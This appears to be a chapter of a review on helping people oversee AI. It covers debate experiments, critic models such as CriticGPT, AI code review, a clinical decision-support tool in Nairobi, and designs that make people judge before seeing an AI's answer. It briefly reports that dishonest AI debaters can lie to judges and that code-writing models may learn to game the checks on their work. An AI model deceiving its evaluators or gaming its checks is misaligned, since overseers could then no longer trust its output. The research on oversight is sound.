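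Michael and colleagues instead did not let judges read the story at all. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who was assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right more often with debates, which were also about a third shorter than the sessions with an adviser. When OpenAI's GPT-4 argued in place of people, the advantage disappeared.

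In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on similar questions. They had GPT-4 Turbo draft each argument 16 times and a second model pick the most persuasive draft. Their 21 trained judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

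More recent studies have tested people who already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. Debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it.

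| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

A single adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. Michael and colleagues chose it as a worst case, since an ordinary assistant tries to be right. The last column therefore doesn't show that debate is better than a good assistant or a list of quotations.

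Comparing debate with a single adviser can also make debate's benefit look larger than it was. Rahman and colleagues report a 15-point advantage for debate among people with mainstream views, but debate raised this group's accuracy by only about 7 points, much the same as for sceptics. The rest of the advantage arose because the single adviser lowered the group's accuracy by 7.5 points.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started about ten points behind the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When judges answered a related question that the debate had not covered, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase that could be due to chance.

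### Why the results differ

Debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Judges who can't read a story have to learn about it from the people or AI systems arguing, and even one unreliable adviser can help. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges already had the story and a selection of quotations, so the arguments had less to add. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate without hidden information has not consistently outperformed judges who answer directly. They also cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that such debates help only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

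Verified quotations matter too. Khan and colleagues removed them in a test with AI judges, and accuracy fell because debaters could lie more easily about a story the judge couldn't see. Accuracy was highest when debaters could present only quotations, without arguments. This fits the results of Parrish and colleagues and of the fact-checking study, in which quotations helped raters but a short debate made no detectable difference. In some debates, the quotations may help judges more than the arguments do.

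Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rely on evidence that the judge can verify. Such evidence is harder to provide outside a reading test. A debater can quote a scientific paper accurately but leave out ten others that disagree, and the opponent can only mention those papers if it knows about them.

The skill of the debaters also affects the result. GPT-4 did badly in the study by Michael and colleagues partly because it seldom engaged with its opponent's points and kept repeating quotations. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. With GPT-4 as the single adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

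In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This supports the idea that truth has an advantage when an opponent can respond. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, which leaves room for improvement. They also warn that a dishonest debater might have strategies that their human debaters never discovered. Results from current models may therefore not hold for models trained much harder to win.

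### Effort, false balance and indecision

Two-sided displays can take a lot of time. Sessions in the study by Rahman and colleagues lasted about 11 minutes, so a judge could complete only five or six an hour. But the house-price experiment shows that a compact display of evidence need not slow people down. Debate makes more sense for a disputed safety test than for routine labelling, unless a quicker method can first pick out the cases that need it.

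A more serious objection is that giving both sides equal space can suggest that their cases are equally strong. Most of the sentences that raters check may be accurate, but a debate presents an argument against every one of them, and some raters who were right will change their minds. In the COVID-19 study, judges abandoned between 12% and 20% of their correct first answers after a debate, depending on how confident they had been. With a single adviser, they abandoned between 27% and 41%. Debate therefore did less damage than a single adviser, but judges working alone would not have heard any argument for the wrong answer.

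The debate results are somewhat reassuring because accuracy rose about as much among sceptics as among people with mainstream views. But judges can pick the right answer and still overestimate how divided experts are, which these accuracy figures would not measure. An assistant that displays weights of evidence can avoid this problem more easily because it can show strong evidence on one side and almost none on the other, whereas a debater has to make the best case it can, even if that case is weak.

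Two good cases may also leave people unable to decide. In the house-price study, some participants struggled when two prices had similar evidence, and either chose the one that looked slightly better or fell back on their own reading of the facts. Parrish and colleagues measured indecision by rewarding judges for abstaining when they were less than 75% sure. Judges abstained about as often after reading arguments and counter-arguments (22.0% of questions) as without them (19.6%).

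Indecision is useful if the evaluator can pass the case to someone else. In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Michael and colleagues hope that judges who can't follow a complicated debate will report low confidence instead of confidently choosing the wrong side. But when their own judges were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

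## Assistants that point out flaws

The assistant reads a piece of work and writes a critique listing the flaws it claims to find, and the evaluator decides which of them are real. This design is simpler than a debate because it has one side attacking the work and no side defending it.

A critique can help when a verdict alone does not, because a flaw is often easier to check than to find. Suppose an AI claims to have solved a logic puzzle with 50 rules. An evaluator has to check all 50 to confirm the solution. If the assistant's verdict is only "wrong", the evaluator must either do the same work or trust the assistant. If its critique points out that the solution breaks rule 31, the evaluator only needs to check that rule.

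One confirmed flaw is enough to show that a solution is wrong, but a solution can still be wrong when the assistant finds no flaws. Some flaws are also hard to check even after the assistant points them out. For example, a reader has to know what the original text contains to confirm that a summary leaves out something important.

### Critiques of summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

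Paid raters then looked for as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. For each passage, some raters worked alone and others saw up to eight of the model's critiques. Some of the summaries were written by the model and others by people, who deliberately hid a flaw in some of theirs.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
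| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of raters' criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first row alone doesn't show better judgement, since raters with critiques might have accepted false ones. The results on hidden flaws are stronger evidence because the people who wrote the flaws knew what raters should find. Those writers also judged whether each criticism was valid, and the share they judged valid hardly changed when raters had critiques. Raters took about as long with critiques as without them.

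Even with help, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Serious criticisms increased, but minor ones increased the most. Raters edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, so the result depended heavily on what the model flagged.

### How CriticGPT worked

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then quoted lines from the answer and commented on what was wrong with them.

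For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They could test the bugs on an AI critic, and the researchers asked for bugs that it missed at least one time in three. Raters can easily tell which critiques found a known bug. When the code had no known bug, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

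The contractors then ranked several critiques of the same code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic through reinforcement learning from human feedback, as it did for ChatGPT.

A search procedure then controlled how many flaws the critic reported. The program made the critic start a critique by quoting some part of the code, which forced it to comment on something, and generated four versions. It kept the two that the reward model scored highest and generated four continuations of each, with another quotation and comment. After four rounds there were 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The program chose the one with the highest value of

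reward score + *m* × number of quoted passages

where *m* sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. If *m* is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If *m* is 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can therefore ask for more reported flaws, and accept more invented ones, without retraining the critic.

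### People, the critic and the two together

McAleese and colleagues compared critiques from three sources on code written by ChatGPT in which an earlier rater had noticed a real bug. The unaided contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. In the combined condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in.

| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
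|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of serious problems | Lowest | Much higher | About the same as CriticGPT |
| Invented or trivial flaws | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to an unaided person's critique | | 62.8% of the time | 60.4% of the time |

Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they improved its critiques mainly by removing false alarms. For the same coverage, the edited critiques had fewer false alarms than the researchers could achieve by adjusting CriticGPT's search. On the harder, hand-inserted bugs, CriticGPT alone caught substantially more than unaided contractors did. The researchers think some experts could have beaten it, since the contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

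CriticGPT also seemed to help outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", and had a second rater review those where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. Some of this difference may come from CriticGPT picking out the more doubtful answers, and some from its critiques persuading raters, since nobody knew the correct ratings.

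In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had generated many solutions to each problem to find a correct one, but only one critique of each solution. They suspect that the critic needed more computing time.

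They also did not test whether raters who see critiques produce better training data. A model trained on such data might improve because raters catch more bugs, or it might learn to make the kinds of errors that the critic misses.

### The cost of false alarms

Evaluators spend time on every reported flaw, including those they correctly reject. Suppose 100 code changes contain 20 serious bugs, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each reported flaw.

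| | Cautious critic | Talkative critic |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 12 | 16 |
| False alarms | 8 | 84 |
| Time to check every alarm | 100 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Time for each real bug found | 8 minutes | 31 minutes |

The talkative critic finds four more bugs, but each takes the reviewer an extra 100 minutes. That might be worthwhile for software that controls a medical device but not for a web page that few people visit. If the reviewer has only 300 minutes and checks the alarms in random order, they will get through 60 of the talkative critic's 100 and find about ten real bugs, fewer than with the cautious critic. The cautious critic would also leave them 200 minutes to read the code themselves. The talkative critic becomes more useful if it ranks its alarms so that most of the real bugs come first.

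The example assumes that reviewers recognise every false alarm. If they accept one in ten, the talkative critic causes about eight unnecessary changes and the cautious one causes about one.

A critic that raises no false alarms may not save time either. In a controlled experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*) had 29 developers review small programs containing planted flaws. Developers worked without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed exactly the planted flaws. The researchers wrote this last kind of review themselves but presented it as an AI's work.

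| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All flaws reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

The differences in time could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that developers saved any. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws on average, and developers who started from them found few of the others. These developers kept 89% of the flaws that GPT-4 reported, but the additional flaws were mostly less serious than the planted ones.

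The AI reviews also changed where developers looked. Developers without help commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for those who had GPT-4's reviews. The AI reviews seem to have replaced part of the developers' own search, which would explain why developers who had them found no more of the planted flaws. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after developers have finished their own.

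### AI code review in 2025 and 2026

Newer critics can explore a whole codebase instead of commenting on a short extract. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI built because AI now writes more code than people can thoroughly check. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, reported in a talk with the same title (2025) that the tool reviews every code change at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive.

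OpenAI chose to limit false alarms from its code review tool even if the tool then missed more bugs, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of the company's post. Developers inside OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. This figure suggests that developers find the comments useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses, because it covers only the comments the tool made.

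In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured missed bugs directly. They collected 1,000 past changes to public software projects that had each introduced a bug, later confirmed by people. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change went in and missed the other half. AI reviewers examined the same changes without being told that they contained bugs.

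The best of the ten models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. A model from five months earlier managed 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Adding its findings to the human reviewers' gives 82.1%:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

This was calculated from separate reviews, and the researchers didn't test people and AI working together. It assumes that people would recognise every correct comment and still find everything they had found alone. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The human score of 50% also results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how many bugs reviewers usually catch.

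The benchmark does not penalize false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers checked only whether any of them described the known bug. The bug appeared in the first comment 42% of the time, in the first three 63% and in the first ten 77%. A reviewer who reads only the first three comments would see most of the bugs the model can find. Asking for a fuller list, ranked by severity, improved detection by up to 5.8% at about 10% more cost, which suggests that newer critics can use ranking to reduce the trade-off that CriticGPT's search controlled.

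The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from one company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the project. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI was better at spotting severe bugs. Newer AI critics may therefore be less prone than older ones to add mainly minor flaws, although Yang and colleagues did not test what people do with the comments.

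Evidence from everyday use is less favorable to AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than they adopted from human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human suggestions did. The adoption rate doesn't measure accuracy, since developers may reject correct suggestions, but someone still had to read the suggestions that developers didn't adopt.

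People and AI also notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. It raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. Those are a useful addition to a human review, but a reviewer would have to discard the rest.

### A critic for clinicians in Nairobi

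A critic can also check the evaluator's own work. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers see most patients. These officers have three years of training and a one-year internship, and they often have no senior colleague to consult. An assistant called AI Consult reads their notes as they type and looks for errors in the patient's history, tests, diagnosis and treatment.

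AI Consult, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, shows its result by colour. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert appears in a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the decision unchanged.

Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half its clinicians access to the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Physicians then rated notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

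| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval | Fewer errors per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 8.8 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 7.2 |

These are substantial reductions for a tool that covers every kind of visit. But the physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, their notes were typically about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes more than better care. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

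### What made clinicians use it

An earlier version of AI Consult worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda made the next version run automatically. The developers first planned to check the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. But by then clinicians had often explained the treatment and felt awkward about changing it, so the developers moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the notes.

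When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became too slow to influence their decisions, so Penda rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average. The company chose GPT-4o partly because slower reasoning models would have delayed the alerts. Penda also made the tool less likely to show a red alert for gaps in the patient's history, because clinicians were seeing too many red alerts and might have begun to ignore them.

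These changes were not enough. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the other group, for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

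The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Penda was improving the software during the same period, so the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of a faster tool. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards them for agreeing with the AI whether or not it is right, which could create over-reliance with a less accurate critic.

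### Better notes, but no clear effect on patients

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

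The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the effect could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

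The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. The trial also found better notes, with about 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. The 2025 study also found no significant difference in how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not better. It is still unclear why better notes did not lead to measurably better health.

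Many conditions seen in primary care clear up by themselves, as trial co-author Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A patient with a cold will recover even if the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, so correcting that error won't reduce treatment failures. Failures were also rarer than the researchers had expected, which made any difference harder to detect.

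Clinicians often didn't act fully on the alerts either. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The trial found no clear change in several decisions, such as when to prescribe antibiotics for a fever, which fits the suspicion that the notes improved more than the care did.

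The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool, because clinicians with and without it worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from using the tool in the 2025 study, which ended four days before the trial began. In that study, clinicians who had the tool began to make fewer of the errors that trigger a red alert.

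An average over thousands of mostly mild cases can also hide rare cases in which the tool helps catch a serious problem. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her notice an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and the trial was too small to measure it.

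### When the critic finds nothing

The first version of AI Consult's colour display had no green tick. Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the tick to show that the check was complete. The tick saved time, but a clinician could easily take it to mean that the decision was correct.

In the 2025 study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final signal for diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its final signal for treatment was green. Both error rates were higher after yellow and red signals, but the error rate for the choice of tests was about 30% whatever the colour. The study did not test whether the green tick made clinicians less careful, but the tick clearly did not reliably mean that a decision was free of errors.

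In software, if nobody else reviews the code, a critic that reports no flaws can have the same effect as one that approves it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of the code changes written by AI agents in popular projects had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents, though some people may have inspected the code without leaving a comment. Earlier research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that when people do take part, they often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

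An assistant may fail to detect a flaw, or detect one but fail to explain it. Saunders and colleagues found signs of the second problem in 2022. Their models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at pointing to the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close the gap. An assistant that can't identify a specific problem might therefore do better to warn that the answer may be flawed than to show nothing.

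The first problem is worse if the critic resembles the system it checks. At OpenAI, the same model writes and reviews code, so a mistaken belief about how a library works could both cause a bug and keep the review from catching it. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted an inaccurate description of a change or an inaccurate code comment. If the agent that wrote the code also wrote the description, the reviewer can pick up the agent's misunderstanding from it.

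In the Penda study, ratings of the notes by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, while physicians' ratings showed 12.7% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. Trębacz warns that models that write code may also learn to game the checks on their work, and that developers may come to rely on those checks too much.

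## Judging before seeing the AI's answer, and other deliberate friction

Tufano and colleagues advise showing an AI's code review only after developers have finished their own. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a design step that makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. It deliberately makes a tool less convenient, because people judge differently once they have seen an answer.

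### The AI's answer as an anchor

An anchor is information that people see early and then stay too close to. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start from the anchor and adjust their answer, but not far enough. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies this to AI advice and adds that the AI's answer limits how far people explore other possibilities. For example, a rater who has read that the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge is "accurate" may look up the bridge's opening date and stop there. A rater who starts from the question might search for the longest bridges of 1937 and find the Bay Bridge.

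Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, measured how accuracy differed between people who judged before seeing an AI's assessment and people who judged after. They asked 150 people in Spain to rate the probability of the defendant's guilt in three criminal cases as low, medium or high. In each case, seven witness statements all pointed to the same verdict. A supposed AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

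The people who judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could answer again. Only 43% were right this time, compared with 34% of the other group when they could see the assessment, a difference that chance could explain. Across both groups, 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment and another 67 chose "medium", possibly as a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessments were again more accurate than those who judged after seeing them. But when both groups could see the assessments, only about 30% of each answered correctly in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

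An AI's answer can therefore influence people who have already formed their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found the same with pathology experts, who made one estimate alone and another with AI advice. Without time pressure, their own estimate had a weight of 0.57 in the final one, and the AI's had 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

### Ways to add friction

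A tool can prompt evaluators for their own answer before it shows the AI's. It can delay the AI's answer, in the hope that evaluators will form a view while they wait. It can hide the AI's answer until evaluators request it, which also avoids the resistance that unwanted advice can provoke. Or it can prompt evaluators for reasons before they accept the AI's answer.

Designers can combine these steps and limit them to certain cases. The prototype in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) first shows eye doctors a retinal image without the AI's assessment and asks them to justify their decision. If the doctor finds nothing wrong but the AI does, the tool asks the doctor to consider the opposite conclusion.

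Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks and reviewed both the AI's plan and its draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. The researchers conclude that combining the two exercises may be ineffective or even harmful.

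### The meal experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report the best-known test of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose from about ten options at each step. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

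Each person in the study tried two designs. One option was working without AI. Other designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. The three forcing designs showed the suggestion only after people answered, waited 30 seconds or clicked a button, depending on the design.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
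| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | | 64% | 48% |
| Whole replacement right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance when people chose which ingredient to remove. They found the right one more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, but still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy over all questions. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing designs chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those with plain explanations, which cancelled most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show which is best.

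Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and liking were also slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is stronger evidence of a trade-off.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people in the upper half, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. In the lower half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing what to remove, so the difference between them is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The upper half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than plain explanations, while the lower half showed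 no such preference.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account of why people need forcing at all. They argue that over-reliance is often a choice about effort. People compare the costs and benefits of checking with those of simply accepting the AI's answer. The paper puts this in words, but a simple version can be written as an inequality. A person checks when

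p × d × B > C

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would lead the person to correct the error, *B* is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and *C* is the cost of checking. All four are as the person sees them. This version ignores the risk that checking leads someone to reject a right answer, which would make it less worthwhile.

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking corrects 90% of its errors, and each right answer earns 50 cents. The expected gain from checking an answer is 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents. If people value their time at 20 cents a minute, roughly what these researchers paid, checking an answer is worthwhile only if it takes less than 27 seconds.

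| Situation | Expected gain | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a large maze alone in 3 minutes | 9 cents | 60 cents | No |
| Follow the AI's marked path in 20 seconds | 9 cents | 7 cents | Yes |
| The same, but a right answer earns 1 cent | 0.2 cents | 7 cents | No |
| The same, for 50 cents, but checking corrects only 30% of errors | 3 cents | 7 cents | No |

Friction makes accepting the AI's answer take longer, which reduces the extra time needed to check it. If a check takes 40 seconds, it costs 13 cents and the person skips it. If the tool makes everyone wait 30 seconds and the person can use that time to check, checking adds only 10 seconds, or about 3 cents, and becomes worthwhile. But the delay doesn't change *d*, so a person who can't recognise the error gains nothing from checking, however long they have to wait.

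Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people in five experiments. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

When people saw only the AI's answer, they over-relied on it more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where it saved a lot of work, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and did no better than the answer alone. In another experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

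These results support the account well, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Anyone who follows the route can see it cross a wall, so *d* is close to 1. Explanations in ordinary language often repeat the AI's mistake without exposing it, as with the false claim about Joe Torre's ranking. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants enjoyed the mazes, which would have made checking less of a burden than in most jobs.

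### Experts who judged first

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight recorded their own assessment before seeing the AI's.

Radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they changed that answer only 5% of the time. Final accuracy was 90% for this group, 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. In this study, judging first protected the radiologists from some of the AI's errors but also made them ignore good advice. With so few radiologists, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

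Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a much harder test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and said that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. They then set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and 0% for the last ten. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before listening. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

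Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first did not improve it overall. In the last block, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The AI was always wrong in that block, so these are also the rates at which physicians rejected its wrong answers.

The study is better evidence that judging first failed to help physicians than that it made them worse. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but scores within each group varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval for the last block, calculated from the reported averages and spread, runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it.

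Among the physicians who judged first, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed about the same throughout, but from the second block on, their final answers were worse than their first ones. Their confidence in their first answers still fell, and sooner than their trust in the AI did. They seem to have taken their growing disagreement with the AI as a sign that their own skill was declining.

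Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

The study has important limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students. Participants couldn't examine the patient and were told only the patient's age group and sex and where on the body the sound was recorded. The AI got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so that block doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's errors.

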